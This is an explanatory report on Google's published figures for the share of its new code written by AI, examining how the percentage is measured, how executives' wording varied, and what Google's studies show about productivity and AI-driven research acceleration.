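# Google's figures for the share of its new code generated by AI

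## What has Google said about how much of its code AI writes?

Since October 2024, executives of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, have stated several times how much of Google's new code comes from AI. The share they gave rose from a little over a quarter to about three quarters by April 2026. Sundar Pichai (2024), chief executive of both companies, gave the first figure in his prepared remarks on Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call on 29 October 2024. He said that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers".

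Pichai made this statement while talking about working faster, just after describing how Google moved the team behind its Gemini app into its research lab, Google DeepMind. He added that AI in coding was "boosting productivity and efficiency". He did not explain how Google measured the share, so a listener could not tell whether he meant a quarter of the lines, characters or separate changes, what period the count covered, or whether it included every team.

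### From the editor to the repository

Some of the differences in wording described below make sense only if you know roughly how code gets into Google's products. An engineer writes, builds and tests code in an editor called an integrated development environment (IDE). When a piece of work is ready, the engineer bundles the edits into a change list (CL), one self-contained code change, and sends it to a colleague for review. The colleague comments and often asks for corrections, while automated tests run. After approval, the engineer submits the change to the repository, the shared store of source code from which Google builds its software. Programmers call this checking code in. A lot of what engineers type is never checked in, because they delete it, rewrite it or abandon the attempt.

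AI can help write code in two different ways. One is code completion, an editor feature that suggests how the code at the cursor continues. It may suggest the rest of a line or a block of several lines, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke or ignores by continuing to type. The programmer still writes the program, with the AI filling in parts of it.

A coding agent, by contrast, carries out a programming task over many steps. An engineer might ask it to replace every use of an outdated function in a program. The agent then searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it has a change to submit. The engineer sets the task and judges the result but may not write any of the code.

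With code completion, the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion as it appears, and a colleague later reviews the whole change. With an agent, the programmer may never accept code line by line, so nearly all the checking happens in the final review. Pichai's 2024 phrase, "reviewed and accepted by engineers", fits both processes, since an engineer can accept a suggestion in the editor or a change list in review.

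### The figures from April 2025 to April 2026

Google gave its next figure six months later, on Alphabet's earnings call of 24 April 2025, when Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked where Google was making most use of generative AI internally. In the official transcript, *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai recalls his earlier figure as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and puts the new one at "well over 30% now". He added that Google was working on "early agentic workflows", which suggests that agents still played a small part. The wording was easy to misread, and CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025), a trade-press report of the same call, gave the 30% as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code.

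In June 2025 Lex Fridman asked Pichai on his podcast how worried programmers should be about their jobs. Pichai replied that Google had given various statistics, and that around "30% of code now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is". The quotation comes from the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, which carries a warning that it may contain errors; the note-sharing site Amplenote also reproduces the passage. Pichai was plainly rounding, and nothing else suggests that the share had fallen since April, when the figure given was "well over 30%". He went on to cite an estimated 10% gain in engineering velocity, which he called the most important metric.

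Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave the next two figures, both in reply to analysts' questions about costs. On 29 October 2025, Doug Anmuth of the bank JP Morgan asked where the company could save to absorb its growing spending on infrastructure. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment already bought, had risen 41% in twelve months. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Ashkenazi cited slower growth in headcount, less office space, more economical data centres and then coding, with "now nearly half of all code generated by AI". She presented the coding figure as an example of a productivity theme Pichai had raised on an earlier call.

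On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held on 4 February 2026, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs similarly asked what efficiencies could help pay for the company's investments. Alphabet had just announced that it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion during the year, about twice the $91.4 billion of 2025. Ashkenazi answered, "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", and added that Google's own engineers then review the code. She said this allowed engineers to do more "with the current footprint".

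Pichai gave the largest figure so far on 22 April 2026, at the opening of Cloud Next, Google's annual conference for its cloud customers. He said that "nearly 75% of all new code at Google" was now "AI generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. *Google Cloud declares pilot era over*, a report in the trade publication Capacity, includes the "nearly". Pichai's post on Google's company blog, The Keyword, gives the figure as 75%, which is the version that spread, for instance through Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The audience this time was companies that might buy the same tools, and Pichai described Google as "customer zero" for its own technology. He also said that the company was shifting to "truly agentic workflows", with engineers directing groups of autonomous agents.

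Google does not seem to have given a higher figure since. One week after the conference, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, repeated the remark about agentic workflows and credited Antigravity, Google's platform for developing software with agents, but gave no percentage in his prepared remarks. His prepared remarks of 22 July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), also gave no percentage, but described how much time a single team had saved. On 21 October, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure. The next day, Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported that Pichai no longer considers the percentage relevant at Google.

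### Comparing the words

The six statements differ in what they count as code, what they attribute to AI, and whether they mention human involvement.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Share | Of which code | The AI's part | The engineers' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Pichai, earnings call, prepared remarks | "more than a quarter" | "all new code" | generated it | reviewed and accepted it |
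| 24 April 2025 | Pichai, earnings call, answer to an analyst | "well over 30%" | code "checked in" | suggested solutions | accepted the suggestions |
| June 2025 | Pichai, Lex Fridman's podcast | around 30% | "code" | generated suggestions | not mentioned |
| 29 October 2025 | Ashkenazi, earnings call, answer to an analyst | "nearly half" | "all code" | generated it | not mentioned |
| 4 February 2026 | Ashkenazi, earnings call, answer to an analyst | "about 50%" | "our codes" | agents wrote it | reviewed it |
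| 22 April 2026 | Pichai, Cloud Next, keynote and post | "nearly 75%" (keynote), 75% (post) | "all new code" | generated it | approved it |

Pichai prepared the statements of October 2024 and April 2026 in advance, and both describe, in almost the same words, the share of all new code that is generated by AI and approved by engineers. The four statements in between were spoken answers, and their wording varies. Comparing the two prepared statements is therefore the best way to describe the trend. According to them, the share tripled in a little under eighteen months.

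Pichai's own wording weakens even this comparison. In April 2025, he described his figure from the previous autumn as checked-in code that "involves" people accepting suggestions, rather than as code that AI had generated. The first quantity could be much larger. Suppose that engineers check in ten changes of 100 lines each, and that in three of them the author accepted a single ten-line suggestion. AI has then generated 30 of the 1,000 lines, or 3%, but 30% of the changes involve an accepted suggestion.

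Pichai probably did not mean to announce a different measure. He was speaking off the cuff ("I think", "it was, like") and treated the 25% as a number his listeners already knew, so the simplest explanation is that he was describing the same quantity more loosely. But this was the only time he explained the original figure, and in June he again spoke of code that "uses" suggestions. His 2024 sentence is most naturally read as saying that AI had written a quarter of the text, though that reading is not certain.

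The figures also differ in which code they cover. New code overlaps with checked-in code but isn't identical to it, because an editor can count every character an engineer enters, including those deleted an hour later, while the repository holds only the code that was kept. If engineers throw away AI drafts more often than their own, a count in the editor will give AI a higher share than a count in the repository. Taken literally, Ashkenazi's "all code" would cover everything Google has ever kept, most of it older than the AI tools. She must have meant new code, and Pichai's speech at Cloud Next supports this, because he gave the same 50% for new code and dated it to the same autumn.

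Her February 2026 statement is the only one that credits the writing to agents. If she meant this strictly, agents alone wrote half of the code, and the lines that engineers accepted through ordinary completion brought AI's total above 50%. That seems unlikely, because three months earlier she had given almost the same number for code "generated by AI" in general, and two months later Pichai was still describing the move to agents as a shift in progress. She probably used "agents" loosely to mean AI tools, at a time when the industry was talking about agents.

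Ashkenazi's figure of 50% may have been current on the call of 4 February, or it may have dated from the previous autumn. If it was current, the share rose by 25 percentage points in the eleven weeks between the call and Cloud Next. If she was repeating the autumn's number, the same rise took about half a year. Pichai's comparison, "up from 50% last fall", supports the slower rise, as does Ashkenazi's description of the figure as something he had mentioned in the past.

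When AI's share of new code rises from 25% to 75%, the share triples, but the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines grows ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. The executives' statements do not show whether engineers typed far less, had AI produce far more, or did some of both. Agents make a large increase in AI output plausible, because an engineer who hands over whole tasks can have several changes under way at once, while completion supplies text only as fast as someone accepts it.

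None of the six statements includes a formula. The executives did not specify the unit, the period or the set of projects, or how they treat code that an engineer has edited after the AI wrote it. Google's engineers have published explicit formulas, but only for code completion, and those formulas can give very different percentages for the same work.

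## What exactly does the percentage count?

In October 2024, Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Four months earlier, two of the company's engineers had published a figure about twice as high. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that code completion was helping to write 50% of code characters, which meant that engineers accepted as much text from AI as they typed. They are unlikely to have halved their use of the tool in four months, and later figures from Google's engineers are higher still. The two percentages more likely differ because Google used different denominators.

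### One measure with two denominators

Google's engineers have measured AI's share of code in characters since at least 2022. In July of that year, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) put the share at about 3% of new code. Single-line suggestions supplied 2.6%, and multi-line suggestions supplied 0.6%. The single-line figure came from more than 10,000 developers and the multi-line figure from more than 5,000, so their sum is approximate. Tabachnyk and Nikolov did not specify whether the total code used to calculate these percentages included text that developers had pasted from elsewhere.

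Chandra and Tabachnyk did spell this out for their 50%. They left pasted text out of the calculation altogether:

> share without pastes = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

Google's engineers later named the measure the fraction of code written by ML (FCML). In the version that Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, use as their main one, pasted text is part of the denominator:

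> share with pastes counted = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + pasted characters + accepted AI characters)

Here a paste counts only if it is under 1,000 characters and is not a whole file. The limit presumably keeps one copied file from outweighing a day's typing. Counting every paste would lower AI's share further.

Tabachnyk and colleagues published AI's share for the same four weeks of March 2025 both with pastes counted (28.7%) and without them (70.6%). The engineers, the editor and the accepted suggestions were the same in both cases.

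Both numbers differ from the acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Google's engineers calculate that rate without counting rejected suggestions that were visible for less than 750 milliseconds, since a fast typist may never have seen them. The rate was 37% in June 2024 and 45% in March 2025, so engineers rejected most suggestions. They could still get a large part of their text from the tool, because accepting a suggestion with a single keystroke added 62 characters on average in March 2025. In 2022, accepted single-line suggestions averaged 21 characters.

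Leaving pastes out of the denominator gives AI's share of freshly composed text, while including them gives its share of everything engineers put into their files. A paste may be a function the engineer is moving from one file to another, a block a colleague wrote years ago, or code copied from a chatbot. Neither formula, as written, credits AI for code copied from a chatbot. The first excludes it, and the second counts it only in the denominator, which lowers AI's share.

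The long-run trend therefore depends on the unstated denominator of the 2022 figure. By March 2025, AI's share had grown about ninefold if the denominator of that 3% included pasted code, or more than twentyfold if it did not.

### Working back from March 2025

Because the two March 2025 figures cover the same work, they can be combined to estimate how much text engineers typed and how much they pasted. Of every 100 characters that entered the editor in those weeks, 28.7 were accepted AI text. Those 28.7 characters were also 70.6% of the typed and accepted text combined, so that text came to about 41 characters (28.7 ÷ 0.706). Subtracting the AI text leaves about 12 characters that engineers typed, and the other 59 or so were pasted.

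The March 2025 figures imply about five pasted characters for each typed one. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2025), another group at Google, found something similar. Their paper *Smart Paste*, which describes an editor feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, reports that Google's developers paste code four times more often than they type it. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they compared characters or separate actions, so the agreement is only rough.

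The same arithmetic can convert the 50% figure from June 2024. If pastes made up 59% of all characters then too, AI text and typing each made up half of the other 41%, so AI's share with pastes counted was about 20%. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, January 2025) gives one more published figure, a 67% share without pastes, which becomes about 27% on the same assumption.

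The paste share may have changed, since engineers who accept more AI text may type less and paste less. The table also shows an estimate that assumes they always paste about five characters for each one they type, as in March 2025.

| Figures from | Acceptance rate | Share without pastes | Share with pastes counted, if pastes are always 59% of the text | Share with pastes counted, if engineers always paste five characters per typed one |
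|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 37% | 50% | about 20% | about 14% |
| January 2025 | 38% | 67% | about 27% | about 25% |
| March 2025 | 45% | 70.6% | 28.7% (published) | 28.7% (published) |

Pichai said "more than a quarter" in October 2024, between the dates of the first two rows. That fits the share with pastes counted, which was rising from somewhere under 20% towards 27%, but not the share without pastes, which was already 50% in June. His next figure, "well over 30%" in April 2025, is a little above the 28.7% that engineers measured in March. But the 28.7% covers only code completion, and Google had other AI features in its editor by then. Nguyen and colleagues credit Smart Paste with over 1% of all code written at the company, and engineers could also select code and describe in plain language how they wanted it changed.

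Pichai's early figures probably count pasted text. This is an inference from how well the numbers match. No public statement by Google seems to confirm it, and the executives may have used a different count that happened to give a similar result.

### How the share can rise without a better model

The percentage sometimes rises because the AI has become better at programming, but Tabachnyk and colleagues also describe two large gains that came from changes outside the model.

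One was a change in caching, which is how the system stores and reuses suggestions. The model needs a moment to produce a suggestion, and each keystroke changes the text it has to continue. A fast typist could therefore see no suggestions, even while typing exactly what the model would have predicted. The new cache reuses suggestions that still fit. If the model has proposed "Build()" after the letter B and the engineer then types u, the system offers the rest at once instead of waiting for a new prediction, which might have switched to "Bundle()". The system could answer 35% of requests from the cache, and the median delay fell by 9%. Engineers saw more suggestions and accepted a larger proportion of them, and FCML rose by 41% in relative terms, which would take a share of 20% to about 28%.

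The other gain came from giving the model more useful context. The engineers filled its input with recent edits from all open files and with passages that shared words with the code around the cursor. In a two-week randomized experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group, FCML rose by 11% in relative terms because the suggestions were better, even though the longer input raised the median delay by 46% and the system showed 5% fewer suggestions.

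If the two effects multiply, together they would raise a share from about 18% to nearly 29%. Tabachnyk and colleagues do not date the changes, so it is unclear how much of the rise between June 2024 and March 2025 the changes account for, but they are large enough to explain a good part of it.

The way the editor displays a suggestion can affect how often developers accept it. Smart Paste used to hide its suggestions as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled away. Nguyen and colleagues kept each one on screen for at least two seconds, and the acceptance rate rose by 30.4%. Many developers had apparently been losing suggestions they wanted by accident.

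These improvements help the people who use the tools and legitimately raise the share, but they make it a poor gauge of how capable the AI is. The completion team was also trying to raise FCML. To avoid doing so simply by showing people more suggestions, it aimed to keep the acceptance rate steady, as a rough check on quality and annoyance.

### What happens to the text afterwards

FCML still includes accepted text that the engineer later deletes or rewrites. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on average, only 54% of the characters from code completion remain in the file half an hour later.

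People also delete text they typed themselves, so the deletion of AI-generated code doesn't justify halving the AI share. A fair comparison requires the survival rate of typed and pasted text, which Google's papers do not report alongside the 54%. If people delete that text just as quickly, AI's share of the surviving code is unchanged.

Developers also sometimes accept suggestions that they don't think are right. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that developers using Smart Paste began to accept imperfect suggestions that pointed in the right direction, because correcting them took less effort than fixing the pasted code by hand. An editor count attributes all the characters in such a suggestion to AI and only the ones typed in the correction to the developer.

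Deleted text is another possible explanation for the puzzle of 2024, but the measured losses look too small. Under this explanation, Pichai's figure left out pastes, as the engineers' 50% did, but counted only code that reached the repository. Suppose 50 characters are accepted and 50 are typed, and that 54% of the AI text survives while all of the typing does. AI's share is then 27 out of 77, or 35%, which is still well above a quarter. To reach 25%, engineers would have to delete two thirds of the AI text and none of their own.

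A count in the repository could also differ in other ways. Nikolov and colleagues mention that Google has long used conventional, non-AI tools to make changes across its whole code base. If Pichai's figure covered everything checked in, the denominator would include those tools' output, which would lower AI's share. This remains possible, but counting pastes explains the published figures with fewer assumptions.

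Some useful work adds no characters. Google runs thousands of experiments on its products, each controlled by a switch in the code, and Nikolov and colleagues used AI to help remove switches that were no longer needed. Most of that work is deleting and simplifying code. A measure of accepted characters does not count it, however many hours it saves. The measure also leaves out the time engineers spend reading suggestions before they accept or reject them. Chandra and Tabachnyk called the percentage of new characters written by AI "a rough measure of impact", and Tabachnyk and colleagues likewise treat FCML as a stand-in for productivity.

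### How agents complicate the count

Both formulas assume an engineer who types, pastes and accepts suggestions, so neither clearly covers code written by an agent. Google could count everything an agent writes as accepted once an engineer approves the change, count only the parts the engineer leaves unchanged, or exclude agents' code. Tabachnyk and colleagues did not design the formulas to settle this. They wrote that tools for more complex tasks had not been in company use long enough to give comparable insight.

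Google has a method that would suit agents better. Nikolov and colleagues used it for code migrations, which are large projects that update old code to a new standard. One migration, in Google's advertising business, replaced 32-bit identification numbers, which were running out, with 64-bit ones. An AI system wrote the first version of each change list, and engineers corrected it before submitting it. The team then compared the two versions character by character. AI had written 80% of the modifications in the submitted changes, and the other 20% were written by engineers or were AI text they had edited.

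This method counts code at the end of the process, so AI-written text that an engineer removes during review does not count for AI. For another migration, which updated old software tests, Nikolov and colleagues reported that about 87% of the AI's code went into the repository unchanged. That is a share of what the AI produced, whereas the 80% is a share of what engineers submitted. The two can differ widely. If engineers keep all of an AI draft and add an equal amount of their own code, 100% of the AI's code has survived, but AI has written only half of the change.

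Small choices about who gets credit for engineers' corrections have large effects on a company-wide figure. Suppose that work in the editor stays as it was in March 2025, with AI supplying 28.7 of every 100 characters, and that agents produce additional changes. If Google credits AI with every character of those changes, they would need to contain a little under twice as much text as the work in the editor to bring AI's overall share to 75%. If it credits AI with only 80%, as in the advertising migration, they would need to contain about nine times as much. Work in the editor has surely changed since March 2025, so these amounts are only illustrative.

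Press reports tend to present the figures as points on a single rising line. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, for example, lists 25%, 50% and 75% in sequence. That is only justified if Google counted the same thing each time. If Google had stopped counting pasted code, that alone could have produced most of the increase. The share without pastes was already 70.6% in March 2025, so the reported figure would have risen from about 30% to about 70% with no change in how anyone worked.

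There is no evidence that Google did this. The figure of about 50% in autumn 2025 makes it less likely, because dropping pastes would have taken the share past 70% in one step. Google more plausibly began to include code from agents at some point, since Ashkenazi credited agents in February 2026 and Pichai spoke of agentic workflows when he announced the 75%. The rise from 30% to 75% may therefore reflect both real growth in AI's output and a wider definition of that output.

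Copied code would be hard to count even under a consistent rule. When an engineer copies a function into a new file and changes two names, nearly all of the text is pasted, and the FCML formula does not credit it to AI. If an agent reproduces the same function with the same two changes, a count based on who wrote the change would credit all of it to AI. Since pastes made up about 59% of characters in March 2025, having agents do this routine copying could greatly raise AI's share without changing the finished code.

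## Does a higher AI share mean faster engineering?

AI's share of new code could rise sharply without engineers finishing their work any sooner. The time AI saves depends on how long an engineer would have taken to write the same code and how long it takes to check what the AI wrote. Google's executives have still presented the share as a sign of productivity, most clearly in Ashkenazi's answer when analysts asked where the company could save money.

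The time saved by code completion can be small. Someone typing 200 characters a minute would need about 19 seconds to write the 62 characters of an average accepted suggestion in March 2025. Engineers accepted 45% of suggestions that month, so they looked at a little over two for each one they kept. If judging a suggestion takes three seconds, the engineer gains about 12 seconds per acceptance. If it takes eight seconds, the gain is under a second, yet AI's share of the text is the same. The typing speed and reading times here are assumptions, and a good suggestion can also spare the engineer a search for the right function name. But when AI text replaces something the engineer would have pasted, it saves hardly any time, because a paste takes a second or two at any length.

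Writing is also only part of an engineer's job. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

> time saved = fraction of working time spent writing code × AI's share of the code × (1 − relative cost of AI code)

The time saved depends on how long an engineer takes to request, read and correct AI code, compared with writing the same code by hand. If engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI code takes them half as long as their own, an AI share of 25% saves just under 4% of their working time, and a share of 75% saves about 11%. If AI code takes them as long as writing it by hand, the saving is zero at any share.

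The formula fits coding agents less well, because they can also save time on work other than writing code. But an engineer may need longer to review a large change written by an agent than one they wrote themselves. AI's share of the code could therefore either understate or overstate the gain.

Tabachnyk and colleagues treat FCML only as a proxy for productivity and write that real changes in productivity are harder to measure. They also report that reviewing suggestions is a major part of the time engineers spend using Transform Code, an editor feature that changes code according to a written instruction. When they redesigned its display to highlight only the lines that had actually changed, engineers spent 7% less time on review. Faster review does not necessarily change how much code AI writes.

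### The experiments of 2022 and 2024

Google's earliest published evidence is dated because it covers code completion and small edits rather than agents. In 2022 Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared more than 10,000 developers who had AI completion with a control group. Coding iterations, measured as the time between one build or test and the next, were 6% shorter with AI. The result was significant at the 90% confidence level, which is less strict than the usual 95%.

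At that time, single-line suggestions supplied 2.6% of new code, so the percentage of time saved was larger than AI's share of the code. Correct suggestions may have saved developers from looking things up or fixing typing errors. Chance may also have inflated the estimate.

Two years later, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomized trial with 96 full-time Google engineers. All had been at the company for at least a year and were proficient in C++. Half did a task with code completion, Smart Paste and a feature that edits code from written instructions, while the other half did the same task without these three AI features.

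The task resembled ordinary work at Google. Participants started from an unfinished change list of ten files and 474 lines, and had to build a service that recorded messages from a fictitious product. They had to navigate unfamiliar code, edit it, update the tests and get them all to pass. Participants with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) when analyzed on the logarithm of the times, which gives very slow participants less weight.

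Part of that difference arose because the AI group happened to include more people who coded a lot. In that group 44% said they coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% in the control group, and people who coded that much tended to finish faster. After adjusting for coding hours, seniority and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. This is more than the 16% gap between the averages because the estimate, too, uses logarithms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted result was no longer statistically significant. The trial makes a moderate time saving likely, but the size of the saving remains uncertain.

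Paradis and colleagues warn against applying the 21% to other tools, later years or the whole company. They were testing their own team's products, and their task had to be short enough to finish within three hours. They also note that an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a widely sold coding assistant, found a gain of 56%. That trial recruited freelancers, whose experience probably varied more than that of Google's staff.

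From 2022 to the summer of 2024, AI's share of the code grew between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending on how one counts pastes. The estimated time saving in the two Google experiments grew three and a half times, from 6% to 21%. The comparison is rough because one experiment timed short iterations and the other a whole task, but it gives no reason to think that time savings keep pace with the share.

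### More change lists, but no less coding time on each

Tabachnyk and colleagues' study of Transform Code is the largest Google study of everyday work. They published it in January 2026, but the data end in December 2024, so it too describes an earlier generation of tools. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using the feature during 2024 with about 18,000 who had not adopted it by the end of the year.

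Developers were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who take up a new tool may differ from people who don't, so comparing their output directly could be misleading. Tabachnyk and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's output changed. Suppose adopters go from 10 change lists a month to 13, while non-adopters go from 10 to 11. The method attributes two of the adopters' three extra change lists to the tool, because non-adopters' output also rose by one. They also adjusted for each developer's role, region, seniority, time at the company and kind of code.

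By this method, adopters submitted 17.5% more change lists a month (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). They also spent 3.6% less time on each trip out of the editor to look something up. But active coding time, the hands-on-keyboard time a developer spends preparing each change list, did not change by a statistically significant amount after adjusting for the change list's size.

These results are hard to fit together. If developers submit 17.5% more changes and each takes as much active coding as before, they must be spending about 17.5% more time coding. The tool may have freed that time by shortening other work, such as searching for information. Or developers may have started using it as they entered a busy period of coding, when they would have submitted more changes anyway.

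Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility. They had no data on when developers were planning and when they were coding, and they say they cannot guarantee the exact size of the effect. They have evidence that some of the effect is real. Output in the two groups had followed parallel trends before adoption. The estimate also stayed roughly the same when they excluded people whose active coding time had changed a lot. However, they do not give the cut-off, and a rise of 17.5% may have been below it.

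The effect was largest in the first two months after adoption, then shrank but stayed positive. Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest that excitement about a new tool could account for the early peak.

Transform Code's usage figures also suggest that it probably did not cause the whole increase. Users sent an average of 11 instructions a week and accepted 68% of the resulting edits, or between seven and eight. To submit 17.5% more changes in the same working hours, a developer would have to finish each one in about 15% less time, which frees six hours of a 40-hour week. Each accepted edit would then have to save about 45 minutes. That seems too much for a feature meant for small edits, whose instructions averaged 37 characters. This estimate is rough, because the number of change lists need not follow hours this closely.

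The study also provides little evidence about code completion, the feature for which Google's engineers have published AI's share. Tabachnyk and colleagues could compare adopters with non-adopters only because engineers had to choose to use Transform Code and started using it at different times. Completion suggestions appear automatically as people type, so the same method would not work. A long randomized experiment could measure completion's lasting effect, but Google would have to withhold the tool from some engineers for months.

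### Company-wide estimates and migrations

The 10% gain in engineering velocity that Pichai cited in June 2025 is an estimate for Google as a whole. He said the company had tried to measure it rigorously and found this difficult. Google reportedly expresses the gain as the extra engineering capacity created by AI tools, in hours per week. By that definition, a 10% gain gives a team of ten engineers about as many extra hours as adding an eleventh would.

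Pichai's estimate of the hours saved with AI is closer to what investors want to know than AI's share of the code, but it is less well documented than the engineers' studies. He gave no confidence interval and did not describe a comparison group. The estimate also depends on how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody observes directly.

The code migrations offer the best comparison between AI's share and the time saved, because Google's engineers reported both for the same project. In the advertising migration, AI wrote 80% of the submitted modifications, and the engineers estimated that it halved the time the work took. They still had to work out which files needed changing and review the results.

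The 50% estimate is the participants' own judgement, which is weak evidence about speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that developers' estimates of their own speedups can be quite unreliable. Direct measurements also remain uncertain. In METR's experiments with open-source programmers outside Google, returning developers using the AI tools of late 2025 finished tasks in 18% less time, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

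METR thinks AI likely sped these developers up, and that the true gain could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from the experiment. If programmers withhold the tasks where AI would help most, because they don't want to do them by hand, the experiment measures only the tasks where it helps less.

When Google announced the 75% figure in April 2026, it also claimed that AI agents and engineers together had completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder. This is a single example that Google chose for an announcement, and migrations suit AI unusually well because they repeat similar edits many times and existing tests can often catch mistakes.

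Even a gain of that size has a limited effect on the company as a whole, because it applies only to migrations. If migrations made up a tenth of all engineering work and every one became six times faster, engineers would save about 8% of their total time.

### No significant speed-up in AI research

Six months after that announcement, Google DeepMind assessed whether AI was accelerating the lab's research. The findings appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which examines the risks of a model the company released that October. This is a safety question because AI that greatly sped up its own development could improve faster than people can test and control it.

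Google's first finding is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from a research idea to a better model, rather than a single step such as writing code. The second finding is that some components of the research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

The main evidence comes from Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, which reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate even though AI was writing most of the lab's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organizational investment. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

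Pichai's 75% is the share of new code that AI wrote, and the 88% is the share of changes in which a person had to take part, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

In a hypothetical set of 100 changes of 100 lines each, an agent does everything up to the final review in 12 changes. In each of the other 88, an engineer explains the problem, redirects the agent halfway through because it has misunderstood, and writes 28 of the lines. AI has then written 7,536 of the 10,000 lines, or about 75%, while 88% of the changes needed a human before the final review. If the engineers had redirected the agents without writing any lines, AI's share would have been 100%, but the same 88% of changes would have needed a human. The two published figures also date from different months and may not cover the same teams, so they can't be reliably combined into a single calculation about Google.

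The 88% also helps explain why having AI write so much code does not necessarily speed up research. An engineer who has to steer most changes can manage only a limited number at once. Researchers must also decide which experiments are worth doing, wait for computing capacity and interpret the results, and faster coding does not directly shorten any of these steps.

AI may still have contributed even if the capability trend held steady. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress would have slowed without AI's help. The finding also covers only the overall pace, so AI could have saved a lot of time on particular tasks.

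Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview published on 29 November, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to its faster release schedule. Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

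Some of the difference may reflect real change, since Google released more Gemini 4 models between the October assessment and the interview. The two accounts also describe different things. AI can be a major factor in recent gains while overall progress continues at its earlier rate, particularly if the work is getting harder, and a lab can release models more often with a smaller improvement in each. The October assessment deserves more weight on whether research has accelerated, because it is based on a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu's remark is a general judgement from an interview.

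By then Pichai himself had reportedly moved away from the percentage. According to Fraga, writing for the Brazilian site Google Discovery, the company now tracks productivity and quality instead. The share also becomes less useful as it approaches 100%. From 75% it can grow by at most a third, however much more work engineers get done.

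## How have outsiders and Google's own engineers read the figures?

Other people had been drawing conclusions from the percentage for two years by the time Pichai reportedly set it aside. Some took it as a sign that AI was replacing programmers, while others thought Google was describing ordinary autocomplete in grand terms.

### AI taking over programming

Much of the early coverage made the figure sound bigger by leaving out the word "new". McKenna's *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (2024) correctly reported that the share applied to "all new code", but its headline dropped "new". Al-Sibai's *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*, on the news site Futurism, also omitted the word from its headline but quoted Pichai's full sentence. ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code* went further and applied the figure to Google's "internal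 source code" in its opening sentence.

Omitting the word "new" matters because most of an old company's code was written in earlier years. If a code base grows by 10% in a year and AI writes a quarter of the additions, that AI-written code makes up a little over 2% of the whole at the end of the year.

Engadget's *Google CEO says a quarter of the company’s new code* specified new code but still concluded that AI was having an "absolutely mammoth impact" on software development, which AI's share of the code cannot establish. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter for software engineers, focused more on the second half of Pichai's sentence, about engineers reviewing and accepting the code. Google runs very thorough automated tests on its software, but it still required a human to check all AI code before it reached its products.

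In April 2026, Semafor linked the 75% figure to jobs. It reported that Snap had cut its planned headcount immediately after reaching 65% AI-generated code, and that employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% since a peak in late 2022. Neither fact is about Google, and the fall in employment could have other causes.

Researchers have mostly used the figures to show how quickly programmers have taken up AI. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economic analysis of AI's effect on open-source software, cites Google's 25% figure for this purpose. It treats AI as making programmers more productive, because experienced developers still control the design.

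Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite Google's 50% figure when discussing AI companies' plans to automate their own research. The figure is relevant because coding is a large part of that research, but they consider the extent of automation uncertain. They also want companies to track other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions.

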